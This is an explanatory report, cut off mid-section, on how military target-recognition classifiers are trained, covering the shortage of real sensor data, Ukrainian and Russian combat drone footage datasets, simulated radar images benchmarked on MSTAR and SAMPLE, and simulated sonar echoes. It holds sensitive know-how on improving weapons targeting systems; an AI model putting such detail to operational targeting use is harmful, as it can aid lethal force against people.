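# Training data quality in military AI sensing

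## Why military classifiers lack real training examples

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of computer programs to detect or identify military objects, such as tanks, ships, mines and submarines, in sensor data. The core of a modern ATR system is a classifier, a program that assigns each sensor reading to a class such as "T-72 tank", "truck" or "rock". Engineers usually collect examples, label each with the right answer and let an algorithm work out the classification rules, rather than writing the rules by hand. The examples therefore limit how well the classifier can perform, and good examples of military objects are hard to get. Developers fill the gap with data they compute, alter or generate, with mixed success.

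### How a classifier learns, and what a test score means

Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds in a photograph and the network returns a score for every class. A formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the correct label. The training algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more photographs many thousands of times. If the network is learning to recognise tanks, the algorithm keeps whatever pattern in the pixels lowers the loss, whether that is the outline of a turret or the colour of the field where the tanks happened to stand.

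A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, so developers divide their labelled data into separate portions. They use the training set to adjust the parameters, and the validation set to compare versions of the classifier and settle choices such as when to stop training. Those choices favour whatever happens to suit the validation set, so the score on that set is a little too high. Developers therefore keep a third portion, the test set, out of the process until the end.

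Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 1,000 test images right. If the images are independent draws from the same source as the readings it will meet in use, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, and the true accuracy very probably lies between 93.6% and 96.4%. This range depends on that assumption. A test set from the same sunny week on the same firing range as the training set provides almost no information about accuracy in muddy conditions in November. Dataset shift is the difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use. A larger test set of the same kind narrows the error bar but doesn't reduce the shift.

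A shift in how common tanks are can make a classifier's alarms less reliable, even if the vehicles look the same as they did in testing. If a classifier flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles, 95% of its alarms will be correct on a test set in which half the vehicles are tanks. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, 10,000 vehicles would produce 95 correct alarms from the 100 tanks and 495 false alarms from the 9,900 other vehicles. Only 16% of the alarms would be correct.

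### Sensors and kinds of data

Radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, and it works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground. In a SAR image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright points where its metal surfaces and corners reflect the pulses. The cluster can change markedly when the tank turns by a few degrees. It also changes with the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal an airborne radar points to image the tank.

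Sonar detects objects with sound instead of radar's radio waves, which seawater absorbs within a short distance. Active sonar emits a pulse and records the echo, while passive sonar only listens for sounds such as a propeller's. Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) uses the same technique as synthetic aperture radar (SAR) to image the seabed, and navies use it to look for mines. Temperature, salinity and depth bend the path of sound, so the same object can return different echoes in different waters.

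Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so they need no light. A tank stands out when its engine is hot but may not when it is cold at dawn. Visible-light cameras record reflected light and produce pictures that anyone can understand, but they fail in darkness, smoke and fog. All of these sensors also pick up clutter, which is signals from anything other than the target, such as grass, rocks or the seabed.

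Measured data are recordings made by a real sensor of real objects. Simulated data are readings that a program computes from a model of the object, the surroundings and the sensor. Altered copies are existing examples that have been changed, for instance by mirroring, cropping or blurring. Generated images come from a generative AI model, without physical simulation. Developers often mix these types. For example, in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, a 2024 review and set of experiments from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues inserted simulated objects into measured sonar data. They point out that altered copies typically add no new information and serve mainly to stop a network from memorising its training set. Simulated data add new views and new objects, but they also introduce a reality gap, the dataset shift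 between simulated and measured data.

### Causes of the shortage

Some of the data exist, but their owners may not share them. A good recording of a vehicle or vessel shows what the object looks like to a sensor and how much detail the sensor can resolve, and armed forces have reasons to hide both. Heslinga and colleagues list restricted access first among the obstacles. Even a developer with clearance for one collection may be unable to combine it with another. *Classified Noise* is a short article on underwater sound from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and intelligence. In it, Philipp Stratmann, chief executive of the marine technology company Ocean Power Technologies, names appropriate training data as his biggest problem. He explains that sounds of military interest "sit in different classified buckets".

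Even ordinary photographs of military objects can be hard to find publicly. In April 2025 the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a US defence information service, publicly requested image collections that could train models to detect military objects from small drones. DSIAC's *What unclassified datasets train artificial intelligence models to detect military objects* (2025) specifies daytime colour pictures of at least 640 by 480 pixels, a very modest resolution, with several views of each object that vary in range, angle, lighting, atmosphere and location. The request suggests that a specialist office had no satisfactory collection to hand, although one may have existed.

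Some military objects have seldom or never been recorded by a suitable sensor. An adversary's new vehicle may be known only from a parade and a few press photographs. Submarine crews on patrol try to avoid detection, and no one can record the sonar echo of a mine that is still in a depot. Heslinga and colleagues identify the scarcity of historical and threat data as a distinct problem, and add that the pace and sensitivity of operations leave many existing records uncertain and incomplete.

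Even when the object is available, recording it costs money. A trial needs the vehicle and its crew, a stretch of ground or sea, an aircraft or ship to carry the sensor, and a careful log of each object's position and orientation. Armed forces seldom publish what these trials cost. Labelling is a further expense. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) gives some idea of the scale, mentioning a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency awarded in 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company. The full amount may never be spent.

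Data also go out of date, because sensors recognise an object by its signature, the pattern they record from it, and signatures change. Heslinga and colleagues list upgrades, paint and camouflage as reasons why data are scarce even for well-established vehicles. A familiar vehicle in an unfamiliar landscape poses the same problem. Changes in doctrine can also make data outdated. If an army that used to move its tanks in columns starts to disperse them under trees, a classifier trained on columns faces a dataset shift even though the tanks are the same. Heslinga and colleagues conclude that a large collection may therefore fail to represent the next mission. This is perhaps the hardest cause to address, because a bigger budget or a wider security clearance would only postpone the problem.

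### Counting the views

The last cause is the sheer number of conditions under which a sensor can meet an object. Suppose a developer wants SAR images of 10 vehicles, at every half degree of heading (720 headings) and from 3 depression angles:

10 × 720 × 3 = 21,600 images.

That is a manageable number. But a turret can point in different directions, the vehicle can stand on different ground, and the classifier may have to work with more than one radar. With 4 turret positions, 5 ground types and 2 radars the count becomes

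21,600 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 864,000 images,

and this allows one image per combination, with no camouflage nets, no open hatches, no neighbouring vehicles and no rain. Each further condition with two states, such as net or no net, doubles the total.

The product overstates the work in one respect. Images half a degree apart resemble each other, and an aircraft that circles a vehicle collects all 720 headings on one circuit. Counted in circuits, the programme comes to 10 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 1,200, or 120 if all ten vehicles stand in view at once. The changes that still take a lot of work are those somebody has to make on the ground, such as adjusting turrets and nets or moving from sand to snow. Much the same holds inside a simulator, where Heslinga and colleagues observe that extra orientations are fairly easy to add, while extra appearances and camouflage types can be laborious. A real dataset is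 thus likely to cover many headings but have little variety in almost everything else, and its total size can make it seem more varied than it is.

### Combat footage as a new source

The shortage has eased for drone video. Drones have filmed the war in Ukraine continuously since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and both governments now offer footage to developers. By December 2024, the Ukrainian nonprofit system OCHI had gathered 2 million hours of video from over 15,000 drone crews, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev (The Japan Times, 2024). However, someone must label the raw video before it can be used as training data.

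Ukraine opened its labelled data to allies in March 2026. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported the defence minister's announcement on 12 March. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's statement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. A later ministry statement, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, gives the size of the collection on its Avengers Labs platform as 5 million frames. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' combat information system, and they show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make about 56 hours of continuous video, but frames picked from many flights are far more useful for training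 than 56 hours from one camera.

According to the same statement, a detection system trained on this dataset finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month. The figure is the developer's own, and the ministry does not explain how it determined the total number of targets, which presumably includes some that nobody found. It also does not give a false alarm rate, without which a detection rate means little.

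Britain became the first foreign partner of Ukraine's AI platform Avengers Labs on 24 August 2026. According to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a ministry announcement, up to 12 British companies will train models inside a protected environment, without direct access to the dataset or the right to download it. The data are anonymised and delayed before they reach the platform, to protect troops. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models there, and three resulting products are in use at the front. The arrangement addresses the secrecy problem well, since companies can use the data without holding them. But outsiders will probably find it harder to check for wrong labels, and the delay means that examples of the newest camouflage arrive late.

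A second Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which the US company Palantir helped create, focuses on aerial targets. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, describes visual and thermal recordings made with different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day, for companies that build interceptor drones. The ministry says real data significantly improve recognition accuracy but publishes no comparison.

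Private sellers have also entered the market. In June 2026 Peter Kant, chief executive of Enabled Intelligence, told DefenseScoop that his company's library now included more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine, with labels for aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can obtain it. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, and DefenseScoop's article gives no count of labelled frames or measure of label accuracy. His sales claim that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type" cannot be right about terrain, because the front has no jungle or desert.

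Russia's defence ministry announced a comparable service on 12 October 2026, in a statement quoted at length in Interfax's *Сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения создан в Минобороны России*. The service gives developers of uncrewed systems access to a store of prepared video from first-person-view drones (small craft flown through a live camera feed) and from other multirotor and fixed-wing types. Deputy minister Dmitry Shcherbinin said more than 40 organisations were connected. The ministry has drawn up a single classification scheme for the labels. Developers upload their results to the service, which checks that they are complete and follow the scheme, though a label can pass both checks and still be wrong. The ministry then trains its own networks on the results. The statement as quoted does not give the size of the store.

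In August 2025, Gazeta.Ru reported in *В российской армии создали базу данных о результатах атак беспилотников* that a Russian army group had built a database of drone strike results for later use with AI. Footage of strikes shows targets that a crew had already found. Vehicles hidden so well under nets that no operator noticed them are either missing from the record or appear as unlabelled background, yet these are the vehicles operators would most want help finding. Ukrainian combat footage must have the same problem to some degree.

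The US Army, which has no such war of its own to film, collects imagery for software that points out possible targets to a human operator, which it calls aided target recognition. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, relays an Army statement that its C5ISR Center, a research centre for sensors and communications, trains the models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so that they can detect hidden or camouflaged objects in poor conditions. The centre has worked with an operational unit to adapt the software and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The account gives neither the size of the dataset nor an error rate. An earlier article, the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, includes praise from a squad leader who tried the system at an exercise, but this is evidence of little beyond soldiers' approval.

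Demand for training data is also spreading to new classes of object. Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) describes a Pentagon project to add target recognition to vehicle-mounted gun turrets and detect small drones at more than 600 metres. Such software has to distinguish drones from birds, so its developers need many images of distant birds.

### The limits of drone video

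The war in Ukraine has produced visible and thermal images, mostly from drones, of the equipment that two armies use against each other in one region. These images are close to ideal for training a classifier that will fly on a similar drone over similar ground, and no simulator offers the same mixture of mud, smoke, damage and improvised armour. Ukraine also shares data other than video. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions a pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors.

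Drone video from Ukraine cannot replace radar images for training a SAR classifier, which needs the pattern of radio echoes from a vehicle at a given heading and depression angle. The footage also lacks any equipment that has not appeared in Ukraine, including most of what a war in the Pacific would involve. The gap is widest under water. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* lists hunting submarines in the North Atlantic among the tasks that drone swarms might take on. However, the more than 6 million detections in the database it offers come from daylight and thermal sensors and include no submarine echoes.

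## Training radar classifiers on simulated images

A developer who has no radar images of a vehicle can simulate them from a 3D model. Published accuracies for classifiers trained on simulated images range from about 20% to 95% on measured images of ten vehicles. Most of that variation comes from how closely the simulation matched the specific vehicles tested and how the developer trained the network.

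### From a 3D model to a radar image

The 3D model is a mesh of small flat facets. The developer gives each facet a material with a set roughness, reflectivity and dielectric constant (how strongly it responds to an electric field). Both the shapes and the materials can be wrong. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) lists the mistakes in models taken from the internet. The bulldozer was 30 cm too long, a fuel barrel on one tank sat too high, and a log strapped to an anti-aircraft vehicle had the properties of metal.

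The program then calculates how a radar pulse bounces off the facets. Solving the wave equations exactly takes too long for tens of thousands of images, so fast simulators combine two approximations. Geometrical optics treats the wave as rays that bounce off surfaces like billiard balls. Physical optics gives the field that the last surface on each path sends back to the radar. Corners matter a great deal because they send pulses back toward the radar. Two surfaces at right angles, such as a vehicle's side and the ground, do this when the pulse meets them squarely, while three surfaces that meet like the inside corner of a box do it over a wide range of angles.

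The echoes add up as waves, so their timing counts as well as their strength. If a pixel contains reflectors of strength a₁, a₂, … at distances R₁, R₂, … from the radar, and λ is the wavelength, the brightness of the pixel depends on the size of the sum

Σ aₖ · exp(−4πi Rₖ / λ).

The factor is 4π rather than 2π because the pulse travels out and back. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the echoes from two equally strong reflectors at the same distance reinforce each other. If one reflector moves 7.5 mm further away, its round trip grows by 1.5 cm, half a wavelength, so the echoes cancel and the pixel goes dark. No simulator can get every pixel right if its model of a bulldozer is 30 cm too long, so developers rely on the broader pattern of bright points surviving such errors.

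The result so far is a source image, a noise-free picture in which each reflector is a sharp point. The program now applies the sensor's transfer function, which describes how a particular radar blurs a point and spreads faint side lobes around it. It also adds thermal noise, the random signal from the receiver's electronics.

Many simulators compute clutter, the radar return from the ground around the vehicle, from a simple statistical model of a rough surface. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) instead pasted the simulated vehicle into a measured scene. Their simulator supplies a mask of the area where the vehicle blocks the radar and casts a shadow. The program cuts this area out of the background, adds noise, and uses the sensor function to blur the surrounding ground into the gap. It then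 pastes the finished shadow back, adds the blurred vehicle, and compresses the range of brightness.

Pasting a vehicle into a scene can leave seams, and a network might detect those instead of the vehicle. The team therefore also tested its two detectors, which located vehicles but did not name them, on measured vehicles in their original surroundings. Average precision, a score that combines missed vehicles and false alarms, was 98% for one detector and 85% for the other, compared with 89% and 91%, respectively, on measured vehicles pasted into new scenes. The detectors probably did not rely on seams, although the unpasted scenes were also easier because they contained no trees or buildings.

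### What MOCEM and Salsa leave out

The French company Scalian DS builds two simulators that handle reflections differently. It has been developing one of them, MOCEM, for more than twenty years for the DGA, the French defence procurement agency. MOCEM searches every facet of the mesh, however small, for known reflector shapes (rough surfaces, flat plates, and two-sided and three-sided corners) and computes the echo of each from a formula. MOCEM leaves out any reflection that doesn't fit one of these shapes, and in its basic setting it follows a pulse for at most three bounces.

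Salsa, the newer program, fires a dense grid of rays at the model and follows each one from surface to surface. It has no catalogue of shapes. Bright points appear wherever many returning rays reinforce each other, including on odd pieces of geometry that MOCEM would discard. However, rays can miss a part smaller than the gap between them, and Salsa doesn't model diffraction, the bending of waves around edges. MOCEM has optional extras for edges and thin wires, but *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared the two programs with these extras switched off. Some of them slow the simulation down, and others need details of the real vehicle.

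A real SAR sends hundreds or thousands of pulses along its flight path, and its view of the vehicle changes slightly from the first to the last. In their fast modes, MOCEM and Salsa both compute a single view from the middle of the path, so they also omit the gradual movement of shadows and the slight defocusing that a real flight produces.

The omissions make image generation faster. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), one graphics card produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes. In 2022, MOCEM had needed two weeks on two ordinary computers to produce the same number. The seven-minute run used one ray per square centimetre. Using one ray per square millimetre took seven hours and did not improve accuracy. With one ray per 1,000 square centimetres, accuracy on measured images fell to 42% because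 the rays no longer captured the vehicle's shape.

### MSTAR and SAMPLE

To find out whether simulated images are good enough, researchers need measured ones. Most use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA recorded and released in the 1990s. Its standard test has ten classes:

- the T-62 and T-72 tanks;
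- the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers and the BRDM-2 scout car;
- the 2S1 howitzer and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun;
- the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

The radar imaged each vehicle from almost every heading. The training set has 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, and the test set has 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. The BMP-2 and T-72 classes each include three individual vehicles with small differences in equipment.

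MSTAR's training and test images differ by only two degrees in depression angle and show the same vehicles in the same places, so a classifier trained on the measured images can also use the background to identify vehicles. Simulated training images lack that background, which makes MSTAR's test images a harder and more informative test of simulated training data than of MSTAR's own.

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) came from the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2019. It pairs each measured image with a simulated one of the same vehicle at the same angle. It has 806 pairs for training, at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees, and 539 for testing, at 17 degrees. Five of its ten classes also appear in the MSTAR test, and the other five include the American M1 and M60 tanks. The headings run only from 10 to 80 degrees, which excludes views from straight ahead, behind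 and the side.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains how the dataset's makers prepared the vehicle models. They used photographs and written records from the MSTAR flights to set the doors, hatches and equipment as they had been during the flights, and checked positions at a scale of about 3 cm. They matched the vehicles so that any remaining difference between the simulated and measured images had to come from the simulation itself, such as its flat, empty ground or its lack of dents and dirt. This matching makes SAMPLE too easy a test of how a classifier will perform on an enemy tank, because developers won't have records of details such as which hatches are open.

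### How the score falls when the match loosens

In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on the measured ones. A plain network classified 64% of them correctly, according to Camus and colleagues' 2022 paper. Standard methods for reducing memorisation, such as adding noise to the training images and switching off random parts of the network, raised the accuracy of single networks to as much as 91%. Averaging over several networks raised it to almost 95%.

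Camus and colleagues then made the test slightly less favourable. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each measured image so that the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart, which is possible only for someone who already knows what the vehicle is. Camus and colleagues undid the shifts and added measured images of other individual T-72s and BMP-2s. The best single network now scored 49%. When the training images were randomly shifted by up to five pixels, the best method scored 66%, compared with 89.5% on the original test. This drop is fairer to quote than one from 95%, because the 95% comes from averages of several networks. The test was still favourable, since the vehicle models matched the real vehicles for three quarters of the data.

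The methods did worse again with downloaded vehicle models and all headings. Networks trained on MOCEM images and tested on MSTAR scored 27% at best, or 54% with random shifts. The method that had scored highest on SAMPLE, at 91%, scored 20%. The failure was not visible during training, because every network converged well on its simulated images.

### Randomising the simulated conditions

Scalian's ADASCA is a training method built on domain randomisation. If a developer doesn't know how bright the ground will be, for example, the classifier should train on every plausible brightness. ADASCA draws new conditions for every image on each pass through the training set. The 2022 version varied the ground's average brightness over a range of about thirty to one, the radar's resolution from roughly 20 to 35 cm, the thermal noise, and the vehicle's position by up to five pixels. It also randomly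 deleted half of the brightest points on each vehicle so that the network couldn't depend on any one of them.

ADASCA also uses adversarial training. For every image, the program computes the small change in pixel values that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. Engineers developed the technique to defend against deliberate deception. Here it presumably discourages the network from using faint patterns that only a simulator produces.

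Camus and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on MSTAR's test images:

| Training on MOCEM images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 23.5% |
| + random shifts | 43.1% |
| + randomised ground, sensor and bright points | 50.5% |
| + adversarial training | 66.7% |
| + larger network | 73.4% |
| + average of ten networks | 74.2% |
| + average over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3% |

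The first two rows apply when the developer has guessed the brightness of the ground correctly. With the worst guess the team tried, random shifts alone gave 25.5%, so randomising the conditions added 25 percentage points, compared with 7 when the guess was correct. A developer preparing for unknown terrain is closer to the worst-guess case.

Clark and Zelnio (2023), in *Synthetic aperture radar physics-based image randomization for identification training*, also randomised their images, making physically realistic changes to targets and backgrounds. But researchers disagree about whether to apply changes inside the simulator or to the finished image. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, prefer to alter the finished image, noting that earlier work varied the number of ray bounces, the noise and the phase errors inside a simulator, with marginal gains and some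 losses. Their program fits three bell curves to the image's brightness histogram, two for ground and shadow and one for the vehicle, and varies each region separately to preserve the vehicle's main features. ADASCA's gains don't contradict their view outright, since it also leaves the computed bounces unchanged and mostly varies the ground and the sensor.

### Results on MSTAR up to August 2026

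The table sets the SAMPLE results beside those on MSTAR. In every row, the developers trained the classifier on simulated images only.

| Work | Test images | Match between simulated and real vehicles | Role of measured data outside training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021 | SAMPLE | Same individual vehicles, matched in detail | Records of the real vehicles shaped the models; test images shifted to line up | Almost 95% |
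| Same methods in Camus and colleagues, 2022 | SAMPLE, harder version | Matched for three quarters of the data | As above, without the shifts | 66% |
| Delhommé and colleagues, 2025, with MOCEM | MSTAR | Not stated by Camus and colleagues, who cite the result | Not stated | Almost 71% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2022, with MOCEM | MSTAR | One downloaded model per class, with known errors | Sensor settings | 75.3% |
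| Camus and colleagues, October 2025 | MSTAR | Downloaded models, not adjusted | Sensor settings | MOCEM 80.6%, Salsa 86.4%, both 87.9% |
| Camus and colleagues, August 2026, with Salsa | MSTAR | Downloaded models, not adjusted | Sensor settings; test scores helped to choose the ray density | 86% with the best single ground, 87% with varied ground |

The 2025 comparison used the same vehicle models, materials and training method for both simulators, so the gap of nearly six points between MOCEM and Salsa comes from how they compute reflections. That is a large gap for two programs that share most of their physics. The gain from combining them is less certain. Combining them scored 1.6 points higher than Salsa alone, but with 3,203 test images, the standard error on a score near 88% is about 0.6 points. In the 2022 study, averages of ten networks varied by almost two points depending on which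 networks were included. The combined training set was also larger, which may account for part of the gain.

The remaining errors make sense physically. The combined classifier mistook 20% of T-72s for T-62s, which are similar in size and shape. Treating the two as one class of main battle tank raises accuracy to 92%. That may be good enough for an analyst counting tanks, but not for one trying to identify a particular unit by its equipment.

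In the 2026 study, Camus and colleagues trained classifiers on images with different simulated ground surfaces under the vehicle and tested them all on MSTAR. Changing the ground alters a vehicle's signature because some of the strongest echoes bounce off both the vehicle and the ground. Accuracy was 77.9% without vehicle-ground echoes, 79.4% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3% and 86.4% with nine rough surfaces. The best surface was moderately rough bare soil, but a developer could only have known that from the MSTAR scores.

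Instead of choosing one surface, the team drew one at random each time an image came up in training. An average of five such networks scored 87% on MSTAR, roughly the same as the best single surface. MSTAR can't show much more benefit from varied ground, because its vehicles apparently all stood on the same field. The evidence that it helps elsewhere comes from simulated test images, which the team distorted to imitate the reality gap. On these images, classifiers trained on one surface lost 3.7 points on average when the surface changed, while those trained on all nine stayed between 92% and 95%.

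Small improvements on MSTAR warrant caution because the same group has used the same 3,203 test images since 2022, so the images have partly become a validation set for its design choices. The choice of ray density in 2026 is one example, though probably a harmless one, since accuracy hardly changed over a hundredfold range of densities. In 2025, Camus and colleagues reported similar results in a blind trial on a different measured dataset, with other vehicles and another radar, where the team that trained the classifiers had never seen the test data. That would be better evidence than any MSTAR score, but they published neither the figures nor the names of the vehicles. Also, Scalian built both simulators, and the only result in the table from another team using MOCEM on MSTAR is the lowest of the MSTAR results.

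Classifiers trained on simulated images are naturally compared with those trained on measured images, which typically score 95% on MSTAR. That score depends on the same individual vehicles appearing in both training and testing. When the French team trained a network on measured images of one T-72 and tested it on another, accuracy on that class fell from 93% to 72%. For the BMP-2, it fell from 80% to 68%. ADASCA with MOCEM scored 77% and 80% on the two classes in 2022 without any measured training images. This doesn't prove that simulation is better, because the comparison covers only two classes and sets an older training method against a newer one. But the results suggest that a classifier trained on measured images of one T-72 recognizes other T-72s less reliably than the usual MSTAR scores imply.

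### Making simulated images look measured

A developer can also try to correct the simulated images instead of varying them. Cha, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to make simulated SAR images resemble measured ones, then used the refined images to train a classifier, which reached 55% accuracy. Later teams used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network alters the simulated images, another tries to distinguish them from measured ones, and the two are trained against each other. Classifiers trained on the altered images reached almost 95% accuracy.

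However, the GAN needs measured images to imitate. Camus and colleagues found in 2020 that their GAN could not refine classes missing from its training data, probably because the right correction depends on the vehicle. If the simulator makes the corner under a T-72's turret too bright, the GAN can learn to dim that corner from measured images of T-72s. For a new vehicle, it has no examples to learn from, and nothing in its training penalises a wrong correction. It may even add features of the vehicles it was trained on. Refinement therefore works best for vehicles that a radar has already recorded, where it is least needed.

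A classifier can perform well with only a few measured images in its training set. *Augmenting Simulations for SAR ATR Neural Network Training* (2020) describes a way to alter simulated images to approximate how they differ from measured ones. With measured images making up 1% of the training set, the classifier scored over 95% on the SAMPLE dataset, compared with 89.6% without the alterations. This is a favourable case because the simulated vehicles in SAMPLE closely match the measured ones.

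### A limit on the error, and the part nobody can compute

Learning theory offers a way to think about all these results. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard version in 2010, a bound on how badly a classifier can do on data that differ from its training data. For a classifier h trained on simulated images, it reads

error on measured data ≤ error on simulated data + D + J.

D is the divergence between the simulated and measured data, as far as this type of classifier can detect it. Any two classifiers that the network could become will disagree at some rate on simulated images and at some rate on measured ones, and D is the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs. J is the best joint error, meaning the smallest sum of error on simulated data and error on measured data that any single possible classifier achieves.

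The proof is short. Let g be the classifier that achieves J. Whenever h is wrong on a measured image, either g is wrong too or h and g disagree, so

error of h on measured data ≤ error of g on measured data + disagreement of h and g on measured data.

By the definition of D, the rate at which h and g disagree is at most D higher on measured data than on simulated data. They can disagree on a simulated image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on simulated data is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these steps gives the bound, where J is the sum of g's errors on simulated and measured data.

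A developer can compute the error on simulated data without labeling images by hand, because the simulator supplies the labels. D requires measured images but no labels, and developers can only approximate it because nobody can check every pair of networks. To get a rough picture of it, SAMPLE's makers ran both kinds of image through a network trained on measured data and plotted the network's internal representation of each image. Simulated and measured images of the same vehicle mostly landed near each other, but the simulated and measured groups did not fully overlap.

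Computing J requires labelled measured data, because J includes an error on measured images. J is large when similar images have different labels in the simulated and measured sets. For example, if the simulated T-62 has the wrong turret and looks like a real T-72, no classifier can label both correctly. If a tenth of the images in each set conflict in this way, and the conflicting images have the same distribution of appearances in both sets, J is at least 10 percentage points, however much simulated data the developer adds.

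The bound also explains why a realistic look is not enough. A GAN that makes simulated images indistinguishable from measured ones reduces D, but it could do so by turning simulated T-62s into convincing T-72s that are still labelled T-62. That raises J, and no test on unlabelled images would reveal the mistake. Randomisation is meant to reduce D by widening the simulated data until they cover the measured data, but it can't correct a wrong turret unless the developer also varies the turrets, as Camus and colleagues plan to do.

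For large networks, the bound is usually too loose to give a useful number. Such a network can distinguish simulated ground from measured ground and could apply separate rules to each, so J may be tiny while D is close to 100%. A developer who wants an actual error rate has to test on labelled measured images, which takes far fewer images than training. At an accuracy of 90%, about 140 independent test images are enough for a margin of plus or minus 5 points, whereas Scalian's training set has 21,600 simulated images. From experience, Camus and colleagues also consider measured images more useful for adjusting a simulation or checking a classifier than for training one, but the images used to adjust the simulation can't also be used to check the classifier.

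## Simulated sonar echoes and submarine encounters

A sonar simulator has to model the water as well as the object, because the same steel hull can return quite different echoes in January and July. Classifiers trained on simulated echoes have still worked almost as well on measured images of simple objects. There is less evidence that this works for complicated objects and unfamiliar waters, and very little for simulations that also include a submarine crew's decisions.

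### The strength of one echo

Sonar engineers measure sound in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 dB multiplies the power of a sound by 10, and an increase of 3 dB roughly doubles it. The scale lets engineers add and subtract effects that multiply along the sound's path. When background noise, such as the noise of wind-driven waves, is what limits detection, the active sonar equation is

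SE = SL − 2 TL + TS − (NL − AG) − DT.

SL, the source level, is the strength of the pulse close to the sonar. TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on a one-way trip, and it counts twice because the echo has to come back. TS, the target strength, is how strongly the object reflects sound. NL is the noise level, and AG, the array gain, is how much the sonar reduces that noise by listening in one direction. DT, the detection threshold, is how far the echo must rise above the remaining noise to count as a detection. SE, the signal excess, is how far the echo exceeds that threshold, and the sonar detects the object when SE is zero or more.

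For a pulse of 210 dB, a target strength of 10 dB, 50 dB of remaining noise and a threshold of 10 dB, the signal excess falls to zero when 2 TL = 160 dB, so TL = 80 dB. If sound spreads evenly in all directions and the water absorbs none of it, the transmission loss over r metres is 20 log₁₀ r, and the sonar detects the object out to 10,000 metres.

If the simulator computes 3 dB too little loss each way, perhaps because it assumes the wrong kind of seabed, the echo comes out 6 dB too strong, about four times its true power. The simulated sonar then detects the object out to about 14,100 metres, where the true one-way loss reaches 83 dB. The error overstates the detection range by a factor of 10^(6/40), or about 1.4, whatever the starting numbers, and doubles the area that one sonar appears to cover.

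Absorption makes the error smaller. If the water absorbs a further 1 dB per kilometre, roughly the rate at 10 kHz, the true range is 5.4 km and the simulated one 6.6 km, a factor of 1.2. The error also partly cancels when the main obstacle is reverberation, the sound that the seabed and surface send back, because the simulator makes the reverberation too strong as well. It does not cancel when developers insert simulated echoes into measured backgrounds, so every target in their training set stands out more clearly than it would at sea.

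### Dummy munitions on the seabed

The Dutch organisation TNO has a synthetic aperture sonar for finding buried objects in harbours and other inshore waters, which works below 30 kHz. Heslinga and colleagues used its recordings of two aluminium dummies representing unexploded munitions. One is a water-filled cylinder with internal structure, measuring 0.5 by 1 metre, and the other is a solid cylinder measuring 0.3 by 0.6 metres.

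The team simulated the echoes with the finite-element method, which divides an object into small cells and solves the equations of vibration across them. The simulated echoes include the reflection from the outside of the cylinder and the ringing of the metal after the pulse hits it. The team varied the viewing angles, burial depth and sediment (sand or mud) to produce just over 1,000 simulated views, which it inserted into measured recordings. It used 400 to 500 measured snippets for the clutter class. It then tested the network on 72 measured images of the water-filled cylinder, 15 of the solid one and 153 pieces of clutter.

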